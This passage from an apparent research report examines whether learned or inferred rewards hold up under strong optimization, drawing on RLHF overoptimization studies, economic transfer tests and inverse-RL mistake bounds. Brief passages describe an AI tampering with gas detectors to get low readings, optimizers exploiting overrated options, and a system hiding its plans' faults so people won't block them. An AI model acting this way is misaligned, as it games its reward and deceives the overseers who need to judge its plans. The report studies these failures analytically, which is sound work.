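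A short trial may not show what longer training will do. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues, who forecast how a policy would respond to deliberate edits of its reward model. Their ranking of the edits was right for the first 30 training steps but had reversed by step 200. But their ranking of real reward-model upgrades stayed correct, so short trials can be informative for some changes.

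Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that each round of retraining reduced overoptimization, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

Not every imperfect reward causes the true reward to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same amount to every true score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which the true reward rises steadily, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

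### Does accuracy predict the result?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Like a transfer test, this checks predictions without optimizing anything. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between accuracy and the quality of the optimized policy. More recent results depend heavily on the benchmark and how the developer optimizes.

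*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark where they mostly had to pick the one correct answer out of four. It then used each model to choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on these tasks, so accuracy predicted the results of mild optimization very well.

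Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results if the reward model and the policy came from the same model family and had similar training prompts. Otherwise, even some of the top-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run rather than the last, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether performance declines late in training.

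Other benchmarks vary even more in how well they predict the results of training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while scores on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlation with results after reinforcement learning was 0.37 for the new benchmark and 0.14 or less for two older ones. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy predicted results poorly, but a score that also checked the reward model's reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with results on one dataset. Researchers have an interest in their own new measures doing well, so these figures need independent confirmation.

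The link is weak partly because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores every good answer 0.501 and every bad answer 0.500 is perfectly accurate, but it gives the policy very little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that such a model can make training arbitrarily slow, so a less accurate model with larger score differences can do better. This failure wastes time but isn't dangerous in itself.

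Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some errors are harmless to training or even help it. Measures that give more weight to harmful errors usually predicted training results better than accuracy did, though sometimes still only weakly.

A learned reward's mistakes may be concentrated in the outcomes an optimizer favors. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Bai and colleagues that a reward model predicted human preferences less well among answers it scored highly. Its average accuracy would therefore overstate its accuracy on the answers an optimizer prefers. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, also cites work by Fluri and colleagues showing that a reward with low prediction error can still lead to high regret.

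### Training a new policy from scratch

McKinney and colleagues studied rewards that had already produced good behavior. They trained a policy and a reward model together. The policy acted, a simulated judge used the true reward to compare short clips of its behavior, and the reward model learned from the comparisons. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from a random start, keeping the environment and the training algorithm the same.

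In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues trained the first policy for between 1 million and 8 million steps but always used 2,000 comparisons of its runs to train the reward model. With more training, the first policy performed better, but new policies trained on the learned reward performed worse. The researchers think this is because a skilled policy produces mostly good runs, so the judge compares one good run with another and the reward model learns little about the clumsy early stages that a new policy has to pass through to become good.

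The problem was easier to see in a simpler environment, where an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The first policy rarely left that room, so few comparisons covered the other one, and the reward model scored some squares in the other room higher than any in the correct room. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Averaging five separately trained reward models solved the problem in this environment, because they seldom overrated the same squares to the same extent. In an even simpler grid, training the first policy for longer did not noticeably harm new ones.

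These failures are particularly relevant to inferred rewards because they occurred without any change in the environment. A new policy visited situations that the first policy had stopped visiting or had rarely visited.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct faulty rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in all three. But in the glucose simulation, performance declined when training lasted much longer than it had during the correction. The researchers recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the correction, which keeps training within the tested range.

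### What the experiments leave open

In most of the language-model experiments, the true reward is another reward model, called the gold model. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident-sounding mistakes, the gold score may keep rising while the answers get worse. The gold score could also fall without people noticing any difference, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* says that its results don't establish a decline in human-judged quality. The measured turning points could therefore be too late or too early. The small environments avoid this problem because the researchers know the true reward exactly, but those rewards are much simpler than what people care about.

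These rewards also come mostly from stated comparisons, and none of the experiments strongly optimized a reward inferred from people's everyday behavior. McKinney and colleagues note that comparisons tend to carry more information about a reward than demonstrations do. Someone judging driving can compare two bad outcomes, but a competent driver rarely demonstrates either. Rewards inferred from behavior may therefore have larger gaps, although behavior can reveal priorities that people misreport when asked.

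The optimizers in these experiments were weak compared with those this report considers. They chose among thousands of answers or trained small policies for a limited time, and they couldn't change the world outside the task. Gao and colleagues expected that their models couldn't deliberately manipulate the proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

It isn't clear how much a more capable policy would change the results. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. But according to McKinney and colleagues, Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents sometimes earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to illustrate this problem, whereas Gao and colleagues used learned proxies but tested only two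 sizes of policy.

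## When is it reasonable to trust a reward outside the tested range?

Learned rewards often fail under strong optimization, but that doesn't mean every extrapolation is unsafe. McFadden forecast how many people would use a railway before it opened, and Wolpin and Todd forecast the effects of a subsidy that no family in their data had received. Economists have a general explanation of why such forecasts can succeed, and if it is right, it might also apply to conditions much further from the data.

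### Preferences that stay fixed when policies change

In 1953, the economist Jacob Marschak asked when a planner needs a theory of behavior. Past behavior may be a good enough guide to future behavior if policy stays the same, but when policy is about to change, the planner needs to know something the change won't affect. What people want is a natural candidate. In the 1970s, Robert Lucas used a similar argument against the large economic forecasting models of the time, which relied on fitted relationships such as the one between inflation and unemployment. Lucas argued that these relationships partly reflected how people responded to existing policies, so a government that changed its policies would change the relationships too.

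Suppose a motorway toll doubles at 8:00, and a commuter has left home at 7:15 for years to avoid the increase. A trend fitted to past departure times will probably predict tomorrow's departure correctly. If the city moves the increase to 9:00, the trend still predicts 7:15, but a model of how much the commuter dislikes tolls and early mornings predicts a later departure.

In the same decade, Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned as Lucas did that a regularity may fail once a government relies on it. But Lucas's argument also suggests a remedy: base forecasts on preferences and technology instead of on patterns in behavior. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (Kline and Tamer, 2024) describes the general idea of structural econometrics as recovering "fundamental" parameters and using them to analyze a changed environment.

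A defender of extrapolation can say that an inferred reward can stay the same when the environment changes. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge of a new design will stand because the strength of steel doesn't depend on the design. If the commuter's dislike of wasted time is equally stable, it should apply to trains and to vehicles not yet invented. On this view, an unusual environment is a problem only if it changes the commuter's preferences or brings in something that the reward leaves out.

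### Few parameters, few ways to be wrong

A second argument for extrapolation is that the inferred reward may be simple. The commuter's utility has only two weights, so a few well-chosen observations are enough to estimate both, and every later forecast then tests the utility. A reward with thousands of adjustable parameters could fit the same observations in many more ways, and most of those fits might be wrong.

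To see how much this could matter, suppose it takes 20 binary digits to write down each candidate reward, so there are about a million candidates. One of them is right, and each test has an independent 50% chance of exposing any given wrong one. After 30 tests, the expected number of wrong candidates left is about

$$2^{20} \times 2^{-30} \approx 0.001.$$

If each reward took 1,000 digits to write down, about $2^{970}$ wrong candidates would remain.

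The calculation assumes that the true reward is one of the candidates. If the commuter cares about danger, no utility made only of minutes and dollars is right. The calculation also assumes that every test could expose every wrong candidate, but a test in which all the roads are equally dangerous can't reveal a missing danger term. Simplicity reduces the number of wrong candidates within a family of rewards, but every reward in the family may omit something the person cares about.

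### Predicting what lotteries are worth to people

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) tests whether economic models transfer better than more flexible methods. It uses data from 14 experimental papers on how people value lotteries. Each lottery had two possible money prizes, and each person stated a certainty equivalent, the sure sum they considered just as good as the lottery. The data covered 44 groups of people, with an average of about 2,750 answers per group.

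Andrews and colleagues compared two economic models with two machine-learning methods. The first economic model, expected utility theory, had one parameter, for how quickly the value of an extra dollar declines. The second, cumulative prospect theory, had four parameters and also allowed for people overweighting or underweighting probabilities. The machine-learning methods were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which gives more weight to similar lotteries. They call the machine-learning methods black boxes because neither contains an explicit economic theory.

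When the methods were trained and tested on the same group, both black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The differences were small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the random forest's.

They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. Prospect theory and the random forest did equally well in favorable cases, with a 5th percentile of 1.02 for this ratio, but the random forest did much worse in bad cases, with a 95th percentile of 6.42 compared with 2.62 for prospect theory.

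These percentiles also give a forecast for a group that nobody has studied yet. With 44 groups, there are 1,892 ways to choose one for training and another for testing. If a new group comes from the same process as the others, the chance that its ratio will fall between the two percentiles is at least

$$2 \times 0.95 \times \frac{43}{45} - 1 \approx 81\%.$$

This guarantee is unusually strong because it doesn't require the model to be correct.

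The economic models had an advantage mainly when the lotteries changed. Thirty of the groups came from a single study of different countries, and nearly all of them valued the same 27 lotteries. Among these groups, the ranges of raw transfer error were nearly the same for all the methods, so the economic models were no better at predicting how new people would value familiar lotteries.

Andrews and colleagues give a simple example of why. Suppose people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory can fit this answer exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery. But suppose people value a second lottery, with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, at $11. The fitted expected utility model predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3.

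A similar pattern appeared in the real data. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the training data came from one of these groups, the random forest's error on a new group averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's. For the other training groups, it was about 1.4 times. Good theory is most useful when the data cover only a narrow range, which is also when extrapolation is hardest to avoid.

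The study supports the structural argument more than the argument from simplicity. Methods with fewer parameters tended to lose less accuracy when applied to a new group, though a two-parameter version of prospect theory lost less than two one-parameter models. But if the black boxes had failed simply because they were flexible enough to learn one group's quirks, they should also have done worse than the economic models when the people changed and the lotteries didn't, and they did not.

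### How far apart the groups were

The groups came from many countries and experiments, but they all answered the same type of question, about lotteries described by two prizes and a probability. The new lotteries had different values for these three numbers, just as the new road had different minutes and dollars. None of the lotteries was a new kind of option, and nobody searched for ones that the models would overrate.

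Andrews and colleagues also show how their guarantee weakens if the new group comes from a different process. Suppose any possible sample is at most $\Gamma$ times as likely under one process as under the other. If the analyst knows how the likelihoods differ and reweights the past errors accordingly, the guaranteed probability is

$$2 \times 0.95 \times \frac{43}{44 + \Gamma^2} - 1.$$

This is 70% if $\Gamma$ is 2 and 54% if $\Gamma$ is 3. If $\Gamma$ is above about 6.1, the formula gives no guarantee. If an optimizer creates options that the original process could never have produced, no finite $\Gamma$ is large enough.

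Policy forecasts raise the same difficulty. Andrews and colleagues mention McFadden's work on BART and say that data from before and after a change like the opening of BART are unlikely to meet their assumption. Their method could still work if an analyst had many earlier pairs of forecasts and outcomes from comparable changes. Economists might collect such a record for tolls or taxes, but none exists for highly capable systems that optimize rewards inferred from everyday behavior.

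Even perfect predictions of a person's choices would not settle what to optimize for them. Prospect theory predicts well partly because it accounts for how people distort probabilities. With plausible parameters, a person treats a 1% chance as if it were about 6%. If they value money in proportion to its amount, they will pay up to about $60 for a 1% chance of $1,000, although the ticket pays only $10 on average. An assistant that maximized this person's fitted utility would keep buying such tickets at $50 each. Buying some tickets may be reasonable if the person enjoys the hope of winning, but if they are just bad at judging small probabilities, the assistant is repeating their mistake on a larger scale.

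### Rival rewards that part outside the tested range

The structural argument requires preferences to be stable. Transfer tests can provide evidence of this, but only for the range of conditions they cover. Two rewards that agree throughout that range may disagree outside it, even if both are simple and would count as structural.

Suppose an analyst considers two theories of how a person values a prize of $z$ dollars:

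$$u_A(z) = z^{0.931}, \qquad u_B(z) = 1 - e^{-z/500}.$$

Each theory has one parameter, and under each, an extra dollar matters a little less as the prize grows. The table shows the sure sum that the person should value as much as a 50% chance of each prize.

| Prize | Sure sum under theory A | Sure sum under theory B |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.75 | $4.98 |
| $50 | $23.75 | $24.38 |
| $100 | $47.50 | $47.50 |
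| $1,000 | $475 | $283 |
| $1,000,000 | About $475,000 | $347 |

For prizes up to $100, the theories' predictions never differ by more than 63 cents. People's answers to the same question vary by more than that, so an analyst would need a lot of data to tell the theories apart. But theory B implies that the person would rather have $400 than a 50% chance of winning $1 million.

Hardly anyone would believe theory B once they saw the last row. We reject it because of what we already know about people and large sums of money, and the tests on small prizes contribute almost nothing. Extrapolation often succeeds because an analyst takes a model to its extremes, notices that one version gives an absurd answer, and discards that version. The method works less well when the extremes are so unfamiliar that nobody can recognize an absurd answer.

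### Calculating the range of forecasts

An analyst who can't test an assumption can still calculate how much a forecast depends on it. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2019) presents a method for doing this in economic models. The analyst replaces the assumption with a set of similar ones, rejects any that don't fit the existing data, and reports the lowest and highest forecasts that the rest produce.

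In one invented example, two firms decide whether to enter each of many markets. The analyst can't observe everything that affects the firms' profits, so the analyst assumes the unobserved part follows a normal distribution. In markets of a certain type, there is a 75% chance that exactly one firm enters. The government then taxes any firm that is alone in a market, and the fitted model predicts that the chance of exactly one firm entering will fall to 14.3%.

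Christensen and Connault then let the distribution of unobserved profits vary, using KL divergence to limit how far it can move from the original. A limit of 0.2 nats allows changes about as large as shifting one firm's costs by 0.63 units, compared with a tax of 1.5 units. Within this limit, distributions that fit the original data give forecasts ranging from zero to about 32%. As the limit increases further, the range widens to 0–37.9% and then stops growing.

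The exact forecast of 14.3% therefore depends heavily on the normal distribution, which the analyst may have chosen for convenience. But every distribution in the final range implies that the tax will cut the chance of a monopoly by about half or more. An analyst who only wanted to know whether the tax would have a large effect could rely on the model.

In their second example, a subsidy reduces the cost of entering a market by 10%. When demand is high, the fitted model predicts that the chance of a firm entering will rise from 93.61% to 94.95%. If the distribution is allowed to vary enough, the predicted chance with the subsidy ranges from 93.61% to 100%, so the subsidy may have no effect on entry in those markets.

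Economists often calculate how quickly a forecast changes when an assumption changes very slightly, then extrapolate to larger changes. Christensen and Connault find that this shortcut works only very close to the original assumption. At a distance of 0.15 in the second example, it gives a range from about 89.5% to 100.4%. The upper end is impossible for a probability, and the lower end is below the true minimum. Even a measure of how far we can trust a model may therefore be unreliable outside the range where we calculated it.

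We can apply the same idea to the commuter. Let $w$ be the unknown weight on each point of danger, which the new-road test couldn't reveal because its roads were equally dangerous. Under the fitted utility, the quarry lane beats the new road by 1.6. The lane is 3 points more dangerous, so the difference becomes

$$1.6 - 3w.$$

If the analyst has good reason to think that $w$ is at most 0.1, the quarry lane is better by at least 1.3. If $w$ could be as high as 2, the lane could be anywhere from 1.6 better to 4.4 worse. The new road beats the motorway by 0.4 whatever the value of $w$. The analyst can therefore trust the recommendation to use the new road while treating the quarry lane recommendation as a guess.

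Kline and Tamer take a related approach to models whose parameters the data don't fully determine. They work out which forecasts are possible under any of the parameter sets that fit the data, rather than choosing one set. Their method also covers forecasts of welfare and allows the same parameters to lead to several outcomes.

The analyst has to choose the neighborhood in these methods. In Christensen and Connault's examples, every distribution in the range fits the original data perfectly, so the data can't help the analyst decide which distance to stop at. The methods also keep the rest of the model fixed. An analyst who never thinks of danger won't vary its weight, and the resulting range will be narrow and wrong. Sensitivity analysis is therefore most useful when we know roughly which assumptions are doubtful, which is harder to know in conditions nobody has experienced.

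### Are there preferences about conditions nobody has faced?

So far, we have assumed that the commuter has a true reward for every situation and that the analyst's problem is to find it. That seems reasonable for the quarry lane, since the commuter already wants to avoid dying in a car crash. But a person may not have a settled preference about living for ten thousand years or merging their memories with a friend's.

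The AI safety writer Charlie Steiner thinks inferred values are like the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature and is useful within a limited domain. At room temperature, for instance, the law predicts the volume of carbon dioxide to within about 2% at one, two and three times atmospheric pressure. But at around 60 times atmospheric pressure, the gas turns into a liquid, which the law doesn't predict.

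According to Steiner, saying that someone prefers two bananas to one means roughly that a model with this preference predicts their behavior well across a wide range of situations. Several models of the same person may be useful, and they can disagree. He suggests treating the preferences as valid in situations where reasonable models roughly agree. The more the models disagree, the less we should trust them.

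Steiner concludes in *Goodhart: Endgame* that a person has no unique set of "True Values" for an AI system to discover. He thinks the idea that the person has preferences breaks down in extreme conditions, where models of the person disagree. The comparison with gases fails here. When the ideal gas law is wrong outside its domain, we can still measure the gas's actual volume, but on Steiner's view there may be no actual preference against which to check one inferred outside its domain.

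Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate an unusual meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, far higher than any normal meal could score. If exactly one model were true and all were equally likely, maximizing the average would mean ordering the meal. Steiner rejects that reasoning because he thinks the models are different ways of describing the person, not rival guesses about a hidden fact. He would give more weight to the pessimistic models.

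Stuart Armstrong, who proved the impossibility results with Mindermann, describes a similar problem that he calls model splintering. People define their values using concepts such as honor or happiness, which work well enough in familiar conditions. In new conditions, the parts of a concept may no longer occur together.

Armstrong separates two cases that call for different responses. In an example of the first, an AI system receives a reward when detectors around the world report low levels of a gas in the atmosphere. Low readings normally mean that there is little of the gas, but if the system tampers with the detectors, they can report low levels when the actual levels are high. People know that they want less of the gas, not just low readings, so the system could learn this by asking them. In the second case, people's preferences are unclear, and asking them may not be enough.

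Medicine has a real example of the second case. For most of history, a person's heart, lungs and brain stopped working at nearly the same time, so nobody needed to decide which of them determined whether the person was alive. In the twentieth century, ventilators could keep a person's heart beating after their brain had permanently stopped working. A perfect record of how earlier generations had treated the dying would not have settled whether such a patient was alive.

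### Could informed reflection settle them?

Many philosophers would say that the ventilator case shows only that people hadn't thought about the question yet. Peter Railton, for example, argued in the 1980s that what is good for a person depends on what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed and reasoned without error. On such a view, someone can have a preference about conditions they have never considered, because there is a fact about what they would conclude if they considered them properly.

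The history of brain death gives this view some support. In 1968, a committee at Harvard proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death, and the law in many countries now does so. People had reasons for adopting this position, including their views on what makes a life valuable. But some religious groups and philosophers still reject the change after decades of argument, even with access to the same medical facts.

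Reflection can settle a preference only if different reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same answer. Steiner points out that someone's view may depend on the order in which they read the arguments for and against it. If so, "what they would want after reflection" could describe several incompatible preferences. Defenders of the reflection view can answer that an ideal process would remove such effects. But people would have to agree on what makes a process ideal, and their answers may depend on their values.

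Armstrong's position lies between these two. He doesn't think there is a complete moral theory to approximate, but he thinks people have rules for extending their values and can recognize some extensions as improvements. An AI system might therefore need to handle only the next few changes in our concepts, not every possible change. This seems more achievable, though it offers little help to a system that moves through many changes at once.

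A commenter on Steiner's essay suggests that we already trust our own future preferences in strange situations because we have no alternative. Steiner replies that he wouldn't trust his own evaluations there, especially if someone had chosen the situations to make his evaluations strange. He would want a trustworthy AI system to recognize and avoid such situations. The commenter agrees that deliberately chosen situations are a serious problem, but says that every available option may sometimes be unfamiliar, particularly if AI systems invent new technologies.

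If Steiner is right about extreme conditions, there is no fact about which reward is correct there, so no transfer test, extra data or better behavior model could confirm an inferred one. Still, almost every reasonable model of the commuter includes a preference not to die on the way to work, however strange the vehicle, so a reward that ignores this preference is wrong even in conditions nobody has seen. But where the reasonable models disagree, choosing among them is partly a decision about what to value, and a good record of predictions doesn't give the analyst or the AI system the authority to make that decision.

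If the reflection view is right, the extrapolation can be correct, and some tests could provide evidence for it. An analyst could use the inferred reward to predict what people will conclude about an unfamiliar question, give them information and time to discuss it, and then compare their conclusions with the prediction. Ordinary transfer tests record only what the commuter chooses on a weekday morning, probably without much reflection.

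## Could a sequence of tests close the gap?

One new road is a weak test, but an analyst could also change a toll, close a junction or follow the commuter to another city, and correct the inferred reward after each failed prediction. Theorists have proved that in simplified settings, a sequence of tests like this can determine the reward, or at least limit how many mistakes a system makes while acting on it. The proofs also show what such a sequence needs to work.

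### Choosing any test

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a learner that learns from the same person across many tasks. In each task, the person maximizes the sum of two rewards. One is specific to the task, such as a reward for parallel parking, and the learner knows it. The other is the person's own reward, which never changes and which the learner has to infer. It might include courtesy to other drivers, so that boxing in the neighboring cars counts as bad parking.

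If the learner can set any task, it can find the person's own reward by binary search. It builds an environment where each state offers only two actions: stay there permanently, or leave for a reference state worth zero. The learner also adds a known reward to each state. The person stays if their own reward for the state plus the added reward is above zero, and leaves if the total is below zero.

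Suppose every state has a value between −1 and 1, and the person values a certain quiet street at 0.3.

| Task | Reward the learner adds | Total for staying | Person's choice | Range left for the street's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Stay | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Leave | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.075 | Leave | 0.25 to 0.375 |

Each task halves the range, so four tasks determine the value to within about 0.06 and ten to within 0.001. In general, reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes $O(\log 1/\varepsilon)$ demonstrations. The person's behavior in one task shows what they would do in every state, so the learner can search all the states at once and needs no more tasks for a thousand streets than for one.

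This result is encouraging, but few learners have that much control. For example, a learner studying a commuter can't offer them permanent residence on a bridge at a precisely adjusted price. The method is hardest to use in the conditions that matter most here, because the learner would have to create those conditions and put a person in them before knowing whether they were safe.

### When the tasks come from outside

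Amin and colleagues also study a learner that can't choose its tasks. Someone else picks them, perhaps to cause as many errors as possible, and the learner proposes a policy for each. The person accepts any policy that loses no more than $\varepsilon$ compared with the best one. Otherwise, the learner has made a mistake, and the person shows it the best behavior. If the reward has $d$ unknown values, the total number of mistakes is at most

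$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}.$$

To do this, the learner encloses all the rewards that could still be right in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in $d$ dimensions, and acts on the reward at the center. A mistake shows which side of a cut through the center contains the true reward, so the learner discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With 10 unknown values, each mistake shrinks the volume by at least 4.4%. The learner never discards rewards within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true one, so the volume can't fall below a fixed size, and the mistakes must eventually stop.

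| Unknown values | Most mistakes if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Most mistakes if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,065 | 1,571 |
| 100 | About 121,000 | About 168,000 |

The number of mistakes therefore rises much faster with the complexity of the reward than with the accuracy required. A better algorithm might make fewer mistakes, but Amin and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any learner makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$. In their proof, an adversary asks about one value at a time and sets each question so that the learner has about an even chance of being wrong. One pass through all the values causes about $d/2$ mistakes and only halves the uncertainty about each. With 100 unknown values and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the learner makes roughly a hundred mistakes.

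The upper bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. If the same task keeps coming back, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, even though many rewards still fit. The car from the earlier example could drive the commuter for years on roads with a danger of 1 and receive no complaints, and it would make its first mistake when the quarry lane became available.

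Amin and colleagues prove that the learner has identified the reward to within $\varepsilon$ once no possible task could cause it to make another mistake, but a learner that doesn't choose its tasks can't ensure that it reaches this point.

The mistake bound also assumes that the person demonstrates a complete policy. If they demonstrate only single trips, the bound grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so ten times the accuracy could require a hundred times as many corrections. The person also has to start each demonstration where the learner went wrong, because if they started from home, they might never get into the same trouble and so wouldn't show the learner how to get out of it. This could be a serious obstacle if a capable system goes wrong in a situation that no person can reach.

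### Choosing the most informative environment

An analyst can often choose which tests to run. A driving simulator, for instance, can easily produce many road conditions, but each demonstration takes a skilled driver's time. In a method Villin and colleagues developed for this situation, the learner first observes the expert in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. From then on, it picks the environment where the expert's behavior should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

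They prove that after this warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available, so many redundant ones do little harm after the warm-up.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 small random mazes with a simulated expert. A version without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of cycling through the mazes for 100 demonstrations. The version with the warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the faster one. The learner often chose mazes with no solution. When walls blocked every goal, the expert wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the squares it could reach equally. So a test can be informative even when the person cannot get what they want.

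For environments outside the available set, the guarantee includes an extra error that no number of demonstrations can reduce. It comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but didn't affect behavior in any of the old ones.

Another experiment suggests how large this error can be. The learner saw 100 demonstrations from ten random environments and was then tested on 1,000 new ones. When the ten environments were all very different, its worst loss on the new ones was 0.029 with active selection and 0.032 with simple cycling. When some of the ten were nearly redundant, the worst losses were 0.126 and 0.196. The variety of the environments seems to have mattered much more than the method of choosing among them.

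### What the guarantees assume

Both sets of results assume that the learner knows in advance what the reward could depend on. Amin and colleagues give every task the same states and actions, and Villin and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features. A capable optimizer can reach or create situations that those states or features don't cover. The analyst could add a feature after each surprise, but each addition would raise the limit on mistakes. Going from 10 unknown values to 11 raises it from 1,065 to about 1,290, and nobody knows how many more features are missing.

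The results also hold only if the behavior model is correct. Villin and colleagues find that when the expert is slightly mistaken about the task, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert performs, and more demonstrations don't remove the remaining error. That may be acceptable for a system meant to match the expert, but Christiano's problem of deciding which parts of human behavior are errors remains for a system meant to do much better than people.

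A further assumption is that the person notices mistakes. Amin and colleagues defend it by saying that if a policy is worse than it could be and the person doesn't realize, it arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for a slightly slow route to work, but if a system proposes a thirty-year plan for a city's water supply, the residents may not realize that it is bad until the wells run dry. If objections lead people to block the optimizer's highest-scoring plans, it can also score better by making those plans' faults hard to see.

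Finally, people have to survive the mistakes and still be able to correct the system. The bound counts a loss just above $\varepsilon$ and the worst possible loss as one mistake each. In the basic version, the person examines a policy before the system carries it out, so even a terrible proposal can be harmless if the person recognizes it. In the version with single trips, the system acts first. People could tolerate a thousand badly parked cars, but some mistakes by a powerful system could leave no one able to correct it after the first.

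### What a run of successes can show

Without any theory of rewards, an analyst can still count successes. If a system fails in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, the analyst needs enough passes to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure |
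|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

This method works for any reward and any behavior model. But the tests must be independent, and 59 mornings on the same new road are closer to one test than to 59.

The tests must also come from the same distribution as the later cases. If 299 random options pass, up to 1% of all options may still be badly overrated. An optimizer that searches 10,000 options could then encounter up to 100 overrated ones, and it would tend to pick one of them. Testing the options the optimizer itself selects would address this problem, but only for an optimizer of that strength in that environment.

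Repairing the reward between tests also makes it more likely that a flawed reward will pass by chance. Suppose developers try 20 different rewards, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and keep the first one that passes 59 tests in a row. Each reward has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The developers should therefore run a fresh set of tests on the reward they keep, and should not use those tests to choose among rewards.

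### Extending the range gradually

If tests only support claims about the range they cover, developers can extend that range gradually. For example, they can test a driving system on ordinary roads, let it drive slightly faster or in a few new towns, and check the results before going further. This way they never need to extrapolate far, and they test the system at each stage as it will operate there.

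This can work very well if the error grows smoothly. In the earlier example, the error grows with the square of the distance from the original tests and reaches 100 minutes per trip at a distance of 100. If the analyst moves in steps of 10, the first three errors are one, four and nine minutes. An analyst who can detect any error above five minutes discovers the problem at the third step and can go back. They also have three points on the curve, which may be enough to work out how the error grows.

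The method depends on taking small steps, detecting a problem before it does serious harm, and being able to undo the last change. A navigation service usually meets these conditions. It can try a new routing rule in one city, compare trip times within days, and restore the old rule that evening. Undoing the change is much harder if an employer has moved its office or people's preferences have changed.

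Small steps do not protect against crossing a threshold if the tests give no sign that it is close. Consider a car on a bend with a radius of 50 meters, with tires that can supply a sideways force of up to 0.8 times the car's weight. The car will hold the road up to about 44 miles per hour. If the driver starts at 25 and adds 5 after each safe trip, the car completes four trips and slides off on the fifth, at 45. Adding 1 each time gives 20 safe trips, but the car still slides off at 45.

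A record of safe arrivals doesn't show how close the tires came to losing their grip. An engineer who measured how much they were slipping might see trouble coming, and one who understood friction could calculate the limit without driving. Gradual testing is therefore safer when people also understand why the system has succeeded so far.

Delayed effects cause a different problem. If developers extend a system's range every month and a harm takes two years to appear, they will have made about 24 further extensions before they see the first sign. They could wait two years after every step, but they would have to know to wait that long, and competitors might not wait.

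Errors can also accumulate when each one is too small to detect. Suppose every extension destroys 2% of the remaining value, while the tests can detect only losses of 5% or more. Developers who compare each stage only with the previous one will never find a problem, even though 50 extensions destroy 64% of what people originally valued. They would notice the loss by the third extension if they compared each stage with the starting point, but that comparison becomes harder as conditions change. For example, someone who moves to a street after the traffic has doubled doesn't know how quiet it used to be.

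Small chances of disaster accumulate in the same way. To keep the total risk over 100 equally risky steps below 5%, each step's risk must be below about 1 in 1,950. Ruling out a higher risk with 95% confidence would take around 5,800 failure-free tests at every step. Developers with a good theory of the system could run fewer tests, but much of the justification would then come from the theory.

### Before and after a system could overpower people

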